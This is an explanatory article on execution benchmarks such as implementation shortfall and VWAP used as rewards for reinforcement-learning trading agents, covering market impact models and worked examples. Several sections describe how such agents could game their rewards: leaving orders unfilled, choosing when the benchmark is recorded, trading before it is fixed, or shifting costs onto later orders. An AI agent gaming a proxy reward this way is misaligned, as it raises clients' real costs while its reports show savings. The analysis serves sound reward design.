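# Implementation Shortfall and Other Execution Benchmarks as Rewards for Trading Agents

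## Large orders, trading agents and proxy rewards

Pension funds, mutual funds and other institutional investors often want to buy or sell more of a stock than the market can absorb at once. They pass the order to a broker, whose software splits it into small pieces and trades them over minutes or hours, a task called optimal execution. Investors judge the result by comparing the prices obtained with a benchmark, usually either the price when the order arrived or the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades in the stock over the same period. The difference from the arrival price is called implementation shortfall.

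Since 2006, researchers have trained reinforcement learning agents to split orders, using these benchmarks as the reward, and banks have since done the same. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, from the research arm of the Canadian bank RBC, describes two such agents that the bank offers its clients. The first uses VWAP as its benchmark. The second, announced in 2022, uses the arrival price, which is the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices when the agent receives the order.

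### Why a large order cannot trade at the quoted price

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. The bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept, and the midpoint is halfway between them. A trader who places a limit order sets a quantity and the worst price they will accept. Any part of the order that can't trade immediately waits in the order book. A trader who places a market order sets only a quantity, and the order trades immediately at the best prices available.

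A quoted price applies only to the shares offered at that price. RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution* describes a market order to buy 2,250 shares when the ask is 166.00. Only 500 shares are for sale at that price. The order takes those, then all the shares offered at 166.01 and 166.02, and finishes at 166.03, which becomes the new ask. The bid doesn't change, so the midpoint rises by 1.5 cents.

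Three cents on a price of 166 is about 1.8 basis points (a basis point, bp, is one hundredth of one per cent). The move is small, but so is the order. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, examined 2.3 million orders that 961 institutions sent to one large broker between 2012 and 2016. The average order was for $287,000 of stock (about 1,700 shares at the price in the example), ran for 84 minutes and made up 4.8% of the volume traded in that time. Funds that want a sizeable stake need to buy many times that amount. CFA Institute's *The New Demands of Optimal Execution* (2026) points out that a manager who buys 2% of a stock's average daily volume does not get the quoted price, because the buying pushes the price up before the order is complete.

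Traders therefore split a large order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. The parent orders in Beason and Wahal's data generated over 300 million child orders, roughly 130 each, and fewer than 0.4% of these were market orders. Splitting gives other traders time to refill the book, but the child orders still move the price. Beason and Wahal found that ten seconds after submission, buy orders priced at the ask and sell orders priced at the bid had moved quotes by 2.03 bp on average. Orders that joined the queue on their own side of the book had moved quotes by 0.84 bp, whether or not they ever traded.

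A buyer who spreads an order over a whole day also risks the price rising for reasons unrelated to the order. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as balancing this risk against the risk of pushing the price up by buying too quickly. Most of the skill in execution lies in getting that balance right.

### Who sees what

The portfolio manager decides which stock to trade, how much and by when. The institution's systems then check the order against internal rules and regulations, and may merge it with other managers' orders for the same stock. The result goes as a single parent order to one broker's algorithm. According to the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, the investor may need only a few clicks on a menu at this stage to set the trading period, the largest permitted share of total volume, and how much of the order other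 traders may see. The algorithm then works mostly on its own, though the institution's traders can watch the child orders and the resulting trades on their screens.

An investor knows why it is trading and what it plans to buy next week. Its broker sees the parent orders of all its clients but has to guess at their reasons, and never sees the orders they send to competitors. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) studies a stylised version of this gap, in which a broker trades with a client who has private information about where the price is heading. In the harder version of the game, the broker observes the price, its own inventory and uninformed clients' order flow, but not the informed client's inventory, signal or current trading rate. It can work out the trading rate only one step later, from the change in its own inventory.

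An execution agent receives detailed data about the market but little about the client. RBC's agent takes in several hundred features. Some, such as recent price changes or an imbalance between buyers and sellers, summarise the order book. Others record what the agent has done so far and how many shares remain. None of the examples that RBC Borealis gives concerns what the client will trade tomorrow. The lack of client data also limits the choice of reward, because designers can only base a reward on data that somebody records.

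### How an agent learns to buy

Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares of a company by the end of the day. The midpoint is $50.00 when the order arrives, so the order is worth about $5 million. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (de Witt and Pakkanen, 2026) divides time into one-minute steps, or 390 in a US trading day. At each step the agent receives the state, which includes the minutes left, the shares still to buy, the bid and ask, and recent volume. It then takes an action, which here is the number of shares to buy in the next minute, possibly zero. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and in current systems it is a neural network. An episode covers one parent order from the first minute to the last.

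The reward is a number that scores the agent's trading. Slippage is the average price obtained minus the benchmark, signed so that a positive number is a cost. If the agent paid $50.04 on average, its slippage is four cents, or 8 bp, or $4,000 on the whole order, and its reward is −8. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher rewards more probable, and repeats this over many simulated orders. The designers write the reward but not the schedule, so the schedule may surprise them.

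According to *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), a paper on one such learning method, agents in this field are typically rewarded for reducing implementation shortfall. RBC's first agent is instead graded on the gap between its own prices and the market's VWAP, which is known only once the period is over. Agents train largely in simulators, partly because mistakes in a live market cost money and partly because past data cannot show how other traders would have reacted to orders that nobody sent.

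These agents do well by their own benchmark. On 4,900 simulated test orders worth $21 billion, the best single agent that de Witt and Pakkanen trained had an average slippage of 2.13 bp from the arrival price, against 5.23 bp for a conventional schedule that follows the market's volume. The difference comes to about $6.5 million. CFA Institute describes each basis point lost to poor execution as a transfer to someone else, so a basis point saved in a real market, unlike one saved in a simulator, comes at someone else's expense. Much of the saving may be money that the fund had been giving away for no good reason, but some of it may be a cost that has moved to where the benchmark does not count it. The question is whether an agent trained hard enough on an execution benchmark will find ways to lower the measured cost that leave the actual cost unchanged or raise it.

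### Measuring and optimising

Execution benchmarks were first used to measure trading performance. A fund can usefully compare ten brokers by their average slippage over a year because the brokers trade in roughly similar ways and differ mainly in skill.

Execution benchmarks already changed the trading they measured when the traders were human. Madhavan (2002), in *VWAP Strategies*, observed that the choice of benchmark affects when traders trade, which types of order they use and where they send them. Traders judged against a full day's VWAP spread their orders over the day. They may also pass up the chance to trade a large block cheaply because they fear missing the average. Still, human traders answer to clients and have some idea of what the benchmark is for, while a trained agent has only its benchmark score to go on.

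This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025). Machine learning researchers call the quantity an agent maximises the proxy reward, and what its designers want the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective under some ordinary range of behaviour, but the correlation may not hold outside that range. One of its examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars move among many human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward average speed, because the two go together under normal human driving. Once the cars are trained on speed alone, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than under the ordinary driving policy.

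*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a typical course in which optimising the proxy first improves the true objective, until the two diverge, and then harms it. Good early results from a trading agent are therefore to be expected whether or not further optimisation would do harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strict definition under which proxies that are safe under any amount of optimisation are very rare. But results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* suggest that hard optimisation of an imperfect proxy can remain useful if the proxy is rarely very wrong, compared with how much the true objective itself varies.

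The long record of using benchmarks to measure execution is therefore weaker evidence for using them as rewards than it seems. Low slippage among human brokers probably does go with low cost to the client, but that is little evidence that the two would go together under a policy no broker has ever used.

Madhavan made a serious reply to this before anyone had trained such an agent. He wrote that a benchmark fixed before the trader receives the order "cannot be gamed" and gives the trader the right incentive to keep costs down. The arrival price meets this condition because no later trade can change it, whereas VWAP includes the trader's own purchases. The argument seems right, but it covers only the benchmark. The shortfall also depends on the prices the agent pays, which the agent can still affect through its trading, and it leaves out whatever happens to the price after the last share is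 bought. Whether that matters depends on what the designers wanted.

### Whose cost?

"Low cost" does not specify whose cost or over what period. On the narrowest reading, the true objective is to minimize the investor's cost on this order. Execution benchmarks were built to measure that cost, and the case for using them as rewards is strongest under this reading.

Investors usually trade a stock more than once. A fund building a position may buy on many consecutive days, and it cares about the total cost of all its orders. In *Quantifying Long-Term Market Impact*, Harvey, Ledford and colleagues (2022) call the usual approach to measuring impact myopic because it covers only the current transaction, even though the first order can affect the execution of the next.

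The two readings can rank agents differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. The fund from the earlier example buys 100,000 shares on Monday and another 100,000 on Tuesday. Agent A has a slippage of 8 bp on each order, and its Monday trades raise Tuesday's opening price by 1 bp. Agent B has a slippage of 6 bp on each order, but its Monday trades raise Tuesday's opening price by 6 bp. Measured from each day's arrival price, B is better on both days, with a total of 12 bp against A's 16 bp. Measured from the price as it would have been without the fund's trades, A costs 8 bp on Monday and 9 bp on Tuesday, or about $8,500 in total, while B costs 6 bp and 12 bp, or about $9,000. B is therefore worse for this fund, although it would be better for an investor who placed one order and never traded the stock again.

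The widest reading counts everyone in the market. When the fund pays four cents more for a share, the seller receives four cents more, so summing over all traders cancels most of what the fund would call a cost. Two kinds of harm do not cancel so easily. One is a price that misleads people who rely on it. The Risk.net column *Markets never forget* argues that impact can produce lasting gaps between a stock's market price and its fundamental value. The other is market disorder. During the US "flash crash" of May 2010, an automated program was selling stock-index futures for a single investor, targeting 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute without regard to price or time. When volume rose, the program sent more sell orders into a market already under stress, according to the regulators' report summarised in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The program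 did not learn and had no benchmark to beat, so it is not evidence about trained agents, but it followed its instructions and some of the harm fell on other people.

A fund's contract with its broker usually covers the cost of a single order, while the fund's savers care about the total cost of all its orders, and a regulator has to consider the rest of the market. A score that suits the contract can fail the savers and the regulator. How much these interests differ is partly an empirical question. If prices returned to where they would have been without the order as soon as it was finished, Monday's trades could not make Tuesday's more expensive, and the investor's total cost would be the sum of the costs of the individual orders.

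## How a trade moves the price, and for how long

After a large purchase, the price usually falls part of the way back over the following hours and days. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise eventually disappears and how much of it the purchase caused.

### A difference that nobody can observe

Market impact is the difference between the price path with an order and the path there would have been without it. Itkin (2026), in *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact*, stresses that the comparison is with this counterfactual path and not with the stock's fundamental value. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, writes the same definition in terms of returns, the price changes over short intervals:

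x = y + j

Here x is the return that occurred, y is the return that would have occurred if the investor had not traded, and j is the impact. Market data contain x, but nobody can record y, because in any given minute the investor either traded or did not.

Suppose the price rises from $50.00 to $50.40 while the fund buys its 100,000 shares. If it would have risen to $50.30 without the fund's buying, the impact is 10 cents, or 20 bp. If it would have fallen to $49.90, the impact is 50 cents, or 100 bp. The trading records are identical in both cases.

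Researchers therefore estimate average impact over many orders, so that unrelated price moves roughly cancel. These moves are large. *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005) studied 29,509 orders in large US stocks that Citigroup handled between December 2001 and June 2003. The average cost, measured from the price just before each order, was 4 bp. Single orders ranged from a gain of 374 bp to a cost of 355 bp, and were almost as likely to show a gain as a cost. *Apparent impact* (Mastromatteo, 2014) puts impact at about one hundredth of ordinary daily price moves. At that ratio, an average over 10,000 independent orders still has a standard error as large as the impact.

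Averaging removes noise but not bias. Mastromatteo models a buyer who waits until the ask holds enough shares to fill the whole order in one trade. Fewer shares are on offer when the price is rising, so the buyer waits longer in rising markets than in falling ones. On average, the price has risen by the time the buyer trades, so a researcher would record a cost even though the buyer had not yet done anything.

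### The Almgren–Chriss model

Types of impact differ in how long they last. Temporary impact affects only the trade that causes it. A buyer pays a little extra to find sellers quickly, and the next trade starts from an unaffected price. Permanent impact stays in the price. Transient impact fades gradually, so a purchase raises the price of the next few trades more than that of later ones. Residual impact is whatever remains in the price when the order is finished, including transient impact that hasn't faded yet.

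The standard model of optimal execution, which Almgren and Neil Chriss published in 2000, has only the temporary and permanent kinds. It divides the trading period into steps of length τ. In its simplest form, for a buyer who purchases n_k shares in step k, the equations are:

market price after step k: S_k = S_(k−1) + σ√τ·ξ_k + γ·n_k

price paid in step k: P_k = S_(k−1) + η·n_k/τ

The term σ√τ·ξ_k is the ordinary random movement of the price, where σ is volatility and ξ_k is a random number with mean zero and variance one. The constant γ sets the permanent impact of each share. The constant η sets the temporary impact, which grows with the speed of trading, n_k/τ. Adding up the payments and subtracting the value of all X shares at the arrival price gives the expected cost:

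½γX² + (η/τ − γ/2)·Σn_k²

The first term depends only on the size of the order. The second is normally smallest when the buyer trades the same amount in every step. But slower trading adds price risk. The variance of the cost is σ²τ·Σx_k², where x_k is the number of shares still to buy after step k. Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimises expected cost plus λ times this variance. With λ at zero, the buyer trades evenly through the day. As λ rises, the buyer trades more at the start, and in the limit buys everything at once.

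An invented example shows how large the price risk is. The fund's purchase of 100,000 shares permanently raises the price by 5 cents, and buying at a rate of 100,000 shares a day temporarily adds another 4 cents. If the fund buys everything in the first half of the day, its rate is 200,000 shares a day, so it pays 8 cents a share over the arrival price, or $8,000 in total. If it buys half in the morning and half in the afternoon, the first 50,000 shares cost 4 cents extra each and the second 50,000 cost 6.5 cents extra, which includes 2.5 cents of permanent impact from the morning. The total is $5,250, so waiting saves $2,750 on average. But with a daily volatility of 2%, or $1.00, the price typically moves by about 71 cents in half a day, which changes the cost of the afternoon's shares by about $35,000 in either direction.

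Both schedules leave the price 5 cents higher at the end, as does every schedule in the model that buys the same total, because permanent impact depends only on the total bought. An agent in such a market can't improve its score by leaving a larger residual impact for the investor's next order, so the worry about Monday's and Tuesday's purchases can't arise there.

### The square-root law

In the equations above, permanent impact is proportional to size: twice the shares, twice the price move. Measured impact grows more slowly. The best-known empirical regularity in this field is the square-root law, which gives the average price move between the start and the end of a parent order:

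impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Y is a constant of order one. With Y = 1 and a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01, or 20 bp. An order for 4% moves it by 2% × √0.04, or 40 bp. If the price climbs along the same curve while the order runs, the buyer pays on average two thirds of the final move, so the slippage is about 13 bp for the smaller order and 27 bp for the larger. The larger order costs eight times as much in dollars, because it has four times the shares and twice the slippage per share.

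*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) provides the most complete test. Earlier researchers had mostly used the records of a single bank or fund, whereas Sato and Kanazawa had every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with codes that let them follow each trading account. They treated an unbroken run of market orders in one direction by one trader on one day as a single parent order, and fitted the exponent separately for each liquid stock. This gave 2,299 data points, with a stock counted twice if it traded both before and after a system change in 2015. The average exponent was 0.489. Simulated data with a true exponent of one half also gave 0.489, so the estimation method explains the small gap. Results for 1,293 individual traders also centred on one half.

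Estimates of Y vary more, partly because researchers measure volatility differently. Sato and Kanazawa's average was 0.84. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, reconstructed parent orders in Apple shares from anonymous data and got 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, give about 0.5 as typical, which would halve the 20 and 40 bp figures above.

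The formula contains no term for speed. Bouchaud and colleagues at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management point out that an order traded at 0.1% of market volume has essentially the same impact as one of equal size traded at 1%. That conflicts with the Almgren–Chriss model, in which slower trading reduces trading costs, and it is evidence against the idea that an agent can reduce impact much by clever scheduling. But the law is an average over orders that people actually sent, at moderate participation rates, so it is weak evidence about schedules that nobody has tried.

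The square-root relationship also does not hold everywhere. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, found no single square-root curve on Hyperliquid, an exchange for cryptocurrency futures. For one common type of order, the exponent was about 0.3, so quadrupling the size raised the impact by only about half.

### Impact that fades

The propagator model replaces the split between temporary and permanent impact with a single curve. Each trade moves the price, and the effect then decays with time:

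p_t = p_0 + Σ G(t − s)·ε_s·f(q_s) + noise

The sum runs over all earlier trades. For the trade at time s, ε_s is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, q_s is its size, and f describes how the effect grows with size. The propagator G gives the share of the effect left after a time t − s. All impact would be permanent if G were constant, and temporary if G dropped to zero after one step. Researchers usually fit a power law, in which G is proportional to (t − s)^(−β) and falls quickly at first, then more slowly. Some combinations of G and f let a trader profit by buying and then selling back, which matters for agents that learn to manipulate prices.

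When impact decays, the timing of an order affects how much of its impact remains at the close. Suppose that each of three child orders raises the price by 4 bp and that half of the remaining effect disappears every hour. An agent that buys at 10, 11 and 12 o'clock pays 4, 6 and 7 bp above the arrival price, or 5.7 bp on average. An agent that buys at 2, 3 and 4 o'clock pays the same. At the 4 o'clock close, less than half a basis point of the morning agent's impact remains in the price, compared with 7 bp of the afternoon agent's. Their expected slippage is equal, so a reward based on slippage does not favor the morning schedule. Real impact decays more slowly than in this example, which narrows the gap between the two agents but leaves more impact in the price overnight.

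The simple propagator does not fit all the facts. Bouchaud and colleagues show that with a power-law G and trades of equal size, impact is proportional to (participation rate)^β × (order size)^(1−β). Impact then grows with the square root of size only if β is one half, but in that case an order traded ten times faster should have 3.2 times the impact, which nobody observes. The decay after an order ends also suggests a β of about 0.2 rather than one half. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) proposes a propagator in which the effect of a child order depends both on its own age and on how long the parent order had been running. This reproduces the rise and the decay of impact, but only if other traders can somehow tell when a parent order began.

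### How much is left, and when

Almgren and colleagues took the price half an hour after the last trade as the permanent level, because their estimates stopped changing at about that point. Several later studies also measured the price soon after an order ended, and found that the price move had settled at about two thirds of its peak. This matched an attractive theory in which neither the buyer nor the sellers gain at the other's expense. Under the square-root law, a buyer pays two thirds of the peak move on average, so a price that settles there equals the average price the buyer paid.

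Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, followed prices for longer. They used data on about 8 million parent orders in US stocks between January 2007 and June 2010 from ANcerno, a firm that measures trading costs for pension funds and asset managers. At the close on the day of the order, impact averaged 66% of its peak. By the next day's close, it had fallen to about four fifths of that level. Almost none of the decline happened overnight, which suggests that impact decays mainly as shares change hands.

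The propagator with β = 0.22 fits this decline well. It implies that 72% of the peak impact remains once the market has traded the same volume after the order as it did during it, 46% after ten times that volume, and 28% after a hundred times. A researcher who measured only the early part of the decline could easily mistake its slowing for a floor at two thirds of the peak. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) built artificial parent orders from public trading records and found the same pattern of decay, with β of about 0.2.

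Longer periods are harder to study because institutions keep trading in the same direction for days or weeks. Without a correction, the price appears to keep rising after a buy order ends, because further purchases hide the decline. Bucci and colleagues regressed each day's return on that day's net order flow and the flow of the previous 50 days to isolate the effect of one day's orders. They estimate that impact levels off after several weeks at a little under half of its value at the first day's close, or about a third of its peak.

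That last figure is uncertain. An order with a peak impact of 20 bp would leave about 7 bp after 50 trading days, by which time a stock with 2% daily volatility has typically moved by 14%, or 1,400 bp. The estimated floor differed by almost a factor of two between large, medium and small companies, although the difference was within the margin of error. When Bucci and colleagues added past returns to the regression, to remove some of what the investors might have known, the floor rose when it should have fallen. They conclude that noise at these lags makes the final level hard to determine. The figures for the first two days are much more reliable, and they contradict the assumption that Tuesday's order starts from a price unaffected by earlier orders. The Tokyo study has no evidence on this decay, because Sato and Kanazawa measured the price only up to the last child order.

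### Mechanical or informational?

A price can stay high after a purchase for two reasons. Suppose the fund buys on Monday because its analysts expect good results on Thursday, and the price rises by 40 bp and never falls back. The purchase may have pushed the price up, and nothing has pushed it back down. Bucci and colleagues call this reaction impact. Or the analysts may have been right, and the price would have been 40 bp higher by Thursday evening even if the fund had not traded. Bucci and colleagues call this prediction impact. In this second case the fund's lasting impact, in the counterfactual sense, is zero, even though the price chart looks the same.

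Economists have traditionally explained price impact by the information that trades may reveal. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, one trader knows what the stock is worth and hides among others who do not. Market makers see only the total flow of orders, so they raise the price when buying exceeds selling, because the buyers may know something. The impact is permanent and proportional to the size of the trade. The informed trader's purchases move the price towards a value that it would reach anyway once the information became public.

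On the mechanical view, buying moves the price because it uses up the shares on offer, whatever the buyer knows. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *The "double" square-root law*, using Tokyo data from 2012 to 2018. They kept the real sequence of trades and prices but shuffled the traders' identities at random, then grouped the trades into parent orders as before. No investor had planned these artificial orders, yet their impact followed the same square-root curve as the impact of real orders. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which the market detects a particular parent order and responds to what its owner might know.

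The experiment does not rule out information as a cause of price impact. Every shuffled trade was real, and if some trades are informed but market makers cannot tell which, they would respond to each trade as if it carried the average amount of information. Truly random orders would be a better test. Maitrier and colleagues mention a 2010 trial in which random market orders moved prices much as other orders did, but it is unpublished.

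Barone and Lillo found contrary evidence in cryptocurrency data. Hyperliquid has a built-in order type that shows everyone the direction, size and duration of the parent order from the start. An investor with secret information would be unlikely to choose it. Barone and Lillo compared 465,000 of these visible orders with 4.3 million hidden ones reconstructed from account records. After adjusting for size, speed and market conditions, they found that visible orders had about 9 bp less impact at completion and about 5 bp less afterwards. However, the traders chose their own method, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Visible orders also attracted more offers from the other side of the market, which would mechanically lower their impact.

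Bonart offers a reconciliation in which traders who look for patterns in returns soon remove any that a regular strategy creates. He derives from this that uninformed trading has square-root impact, while informed trading has impact closer to proportional. Bouchaud and colleagues reply that the derivation works only if an anonymous market can separate one investor's trades from everyone else's. They add that orders placed weeks apart, with no regular pattern to learn, seem to follow the square-root law too. Bonart maintains that competition among traders is enough, without anyone being identified. His argument also implies a risk in training an agent against a fitted impact formula, and this risk remains even if his derivation fails, because it depends only on other traders adapting. The formula describes how the market has adapted to existing strategies, so a new style of trading may change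 it and cancel the gains that the optimiser found.

The answer to this dispute determines how much of the cost measured by an execution benchmark the agent could have avoided. Slippage from the arrival price counts the whole price rise during a buy order as the agent's cost, including any part that would have happened without the order. If an agent's clients are often right about the next few hours, training on slippage will favour buying early. That is sensible for those clients, but wasteful for a pension fund just investing this month's contributions.

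The dispute also affects how to interpret the third of impact that lasts. Bucci and colleagues note that the impact of informed orders should not decay and that of uninformed orders should decay towards zero, so a floor of one third could mean that a third of the orders were informed. They cite an earlier analysis of Capital Fund Management's trades that removed the effect of the fund's predictions and found only 15% of the initial impact left after 15 days.

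The impact over the first days is easier to interpret. Two thirds of the peak impact is still in the price at the close, and about half of that later disappears. The half that disappears can hardly be information, since correct information would have kept the price up. For an order with a peak impact of 20 bp, about 7 bp of mechanical impact is therefore still in the price when the market opens the next morning, even if all the impact that lasts longer reflects news. A fund that buys more that day pays most of this 7 bp through the higher price.

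## Implementation shortfall: what it counts and what it misses

Implementation shortfall is the gap between an investor's real portfolio and an imaginary one, usually called the paper portfolio. The paper portfolio holds every share the investor wanted, bought at the midpoint at the moment of decision with no trading costs. *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) traces the comparison to a 1981 article by Treynor, and *The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) gave it its name.

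The gap can be large. Leinweber's example is Value Line, an investment newsletter that also ran a fund on its own recommendations. From 1979 to 1991, the recommended portfolio returned 26.2% a year on paper and the fund returned 16.1%. At those rates, $1,000 grows in twelve years to about $16,300 on paper and $6,000 in the fund. The fund waited briefly after each publication to avoid trading ahead of subscribers, so it probably paid prices they had already pushed up.

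### Perold's formula

For a single buy order, the definition becomes:

shortfall = X(P_N − P_d) − Σ x_j(P_N − p_j) + fees

Here X is the number of shares the investor wanted, x_j is the number bought in trade j, and p_j is the price of that trade. P_d is the decision price and P_N is the market price at the end of the trading period. The first term is the paper profit and the second is the real profit before fees. Cesari, Marzo and Zagaglia (2012), in *Effective Trade Execution*, also give a longer version that brings in the arrival price, P_0. With F for the number of shares actually bought, it is:

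shortfall = F(P_0 − P_d) + Σ x_j(p_j − P_0) + (X − F)(P_N − P_d) + fees

The terms are the delay cost, the trading cost, the opportunity cost of the shares not bought, and the fees. (Cesari and colleagues print the delay term with its sign reversed, which would turn a price rise before the order arrives into a gain for the buyer.)

Suppose the fund decides to buy 100,000 shares when the midpoint is $50.00. By the time the order reaches the agent, the midpoint is $50.05. The agent buys 80,000 shares at an average of $50.20, and the price ends the day at $50.60.

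| Component | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 80,000 × ($50.05 − $50.00) | $4,000 |
| Trading | 80,000 × ($50.20 − $50.05) | $12,000 |
| Opportunity | 20,000 × ($50.60 − $50.00) | $12,000 |
| Total before fees | | $28,000 |

The paper portfolio gained $60,000 and the real one gained $32,000, a difference of the same $28,000. That is 56 bp of the paper portfolio's initial value of $5 million. Slippage from the arrival price on the 80,000 shares bought is 15 cents a share, or about 30 bp.

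The smaller number is closer to what traders now mean by implementation shortfall. According to *Transaction costs* (Hasbrouck, 2015), they usually compute it for each order as the trade price minus the benchmark, and either leave out commissions, delay costs and opportunity costs or list them separately. Leaving out delay costs is fair to the agent, which had no control over the price before the order arrived, but leaving out opportunity costs ignores the shares it failed to buy, and it had some control over how many there were.

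### Why a fixed benchmark should be safe

A trader can improve a slippage score by getting better prices or by moving the benchmark. Madhavan considered a benchmark fixed in advance impossible to game because only better prices can then improve the score. He contrasted it with benchmarks taken after the trade, such as the closing price. A buyer who pushes the price up for the rest of the day also pushes up the close, so a buyer judged against the close has no reason to limit permanent impact. Mittal, in *Implementation Shortfall*, an article from the brokerage ITG, argued more generally that traders can influence any benchmark that includes future prices.

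The argument depends on four premises, some of which Madhavan leaves implicit. The agent must have no influence over the benchmark price, the score must cover the whole order, the order's costs must fall within the period scored, and the sample of orders must be large enough for the average score to reflect trading skill more than luck. The evidence on residual impact counts against the third premise, since much of an order's impact is still in the price at the close. The other three depend largely on how a broker sets up the measurement. For testing them, the true objective is the narrow one, the investor's cost on this order.

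### Counting the whole order

Suppose the last 30,000 of the agent's 80,000 shares cost $50.30 each, so the first 50,000 cost $50.14 on average. An agent that stopped after 50,000 would have slippage of 9 cents a share on its purchases, or 18 bp instead of 30. If the price still ended at $50.60, the full shortfall would rise from $28,000 to $37,000, or 74 bp. The final price might be somewhat lower without the later purchases, but stopping would reduce the shortfall only if that price were below $50.42. An agent rewarded only on completed purchases would learn to stop buying when the price rises, so a fund that bought because it expected a rise would end up with the fewest shares when it was right.

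Hasbrouck gives an example in which the same bias appears without any market impact. The ask starts at $10.00 and moves up or down by one cent, with equal probability, in each of three minutes. A buyer using a market order pays $10.00. A limit order at $9.99 trades on five of the eight possible price paths, saving the buyer one cent, or 10 bp, on each. On the other three paths the buyer must buy at the end, twice at $10.01 and once at $10.03. The average price over all eight paths is $10.00, so the limit order saves nothing on average.

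A trained agent could take this further with a limit order at $9.97, which trades on only one path in eight, but at three cents less than a market order. A reward based on the average price per share bought would rank this order above every other in the example. If the reward instead added up the cents saved and gave zero for shares not bought, the order at $9.99 would score highest, with an average saving of five eighths of a cent that the investor never receives.

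The obvious fix is to charge the agent for the shares it leaves unfilled. Hasbrouck (2018), in *Trading/transaction cost analysis (TCA)*, describes a rule that treats those shares as bought at the closing price. In his example, the midpoint is $50.10, the buyer's $50.00 bid never fills, and the stock closes at $52. The shortfall, measured from the midpoint, is $1.90 a share.

This rule is reasonable for measuring a broker but seriously flawed as a reward, because the assumed purchase at the close incurs no spread and does not move the price. If the price is as likely to fall as to rise, an agent that buys nothing all day has an expected shortfall of zero. An agent that buys 1% of the day's volume pays about 13 bp under the square-root law. Unless prices tend to rise after clients place buy orders, the best policy under this reward is not to trade. Real purchases at the close would cost more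 than the rule assumes, and Madhavan cites his own earlier finding that prices respond more strongly to orders at that time of day.

Requiring the agent to finish the order removes the problem, because every share then has an actual execution price. Hasbrouck describes a similar order type on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, a limit order that turns into an order for the closing auction if it hasn't traded by the end of the session.

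Selection can also occur across orders. Madhavan warns that a trader with a list of stocks and freedom over timing can trade the parts of the list that look favourable and leave the rest. An agent can do this even if it finishes every order it starts, so the score has to include all the orders the client sent, even those the agent never starts.

### Who starts the clock

The agent can influence the arrival price unless someone else decides when to record it, and practice varies. Madhavan's list of pre-trade benchmarks includes the midpoint at the time of the order's first trade. An agent that chooses when to make its first trade also chooses that benchmark. Suppose the price is $50.05 when the order arrives, and the agent waits until it reaches $50.30, then buys at an average of $50.40. Its slippage is 20 bp measured from the price at the first trade and 70 bp measured from the price when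 the order arrived.

Waiting to trade costs the investor money on average because, as Hasbrouck notes, prices generally move away from a large order while a trader works on it, even apart from the impact of the trades. Fund managers blame brokers for leaking their intentions, though other funds may be acting on the same signals. Whatever the cause, a score that starts with the first trade leaves out the cost of waiting. The agent can also improve its score by choosing when to start. Hasbrouck gives the case of a trader who has a week to buy a stock and whose benchmark is the VWAP of the day on which trading starts. The trader waits until late on a day when the price has fallen well below that day's average.

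An agent could also trade before the benchmark is recorded. Suppose the broker's system records the arrival price a minute late, and in that minute the agent buys 20,000 shares and raises the midpoint from $50.05 to $50.10. The benchmark for the remaining 80,000 shares is now five cents too high, which understates their cost by $4,000. The agent may not need to buy at all, since a limit order to buy above the current bid raises the midpoint as soon as it enters the book. A designer could allow this by accident. Hasbrouck points out that time-stamp errors can distort midpoint benchmarks, and a learning algorithm will reinforce any behaviour that such an error rewards.

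Brokers can prevent most of this by taking the arrival price from the client's own record of when it sent the order. That protects a single order, but a client's earlier orders can still raise the arrival price of a later one. The decision price would be safer because it comes before the broker knows about the order, but investors often don't record it. According to Madhavan, analysts commonly substitute the previous day's close or the price before the first in a series of orders.

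The previous close is certainly beyond the agent's influence, but it can be a poor measure of the agent's work. Hasbrouck illustrates this with an invented hedge fund whose manager orders a purchase of Microsoft shares at 9 a.m., before the market opens, and a sale a few days later. The fund makes 31 cents a share. Measured from the previous day's closing prices, the trader contributed 36 cents and the manager's decisions lost 5 cents. Measured from the opening prices on the two days, the trader contributed $1.01 and the manager lost 70 cents. The trades are the same in both cases. (Strictly, the opening price fails Madhavan's condition, because the trader already has the order when the market opens, but 10,000 shares would hardly move Microsoft.)

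### How many orders it takes

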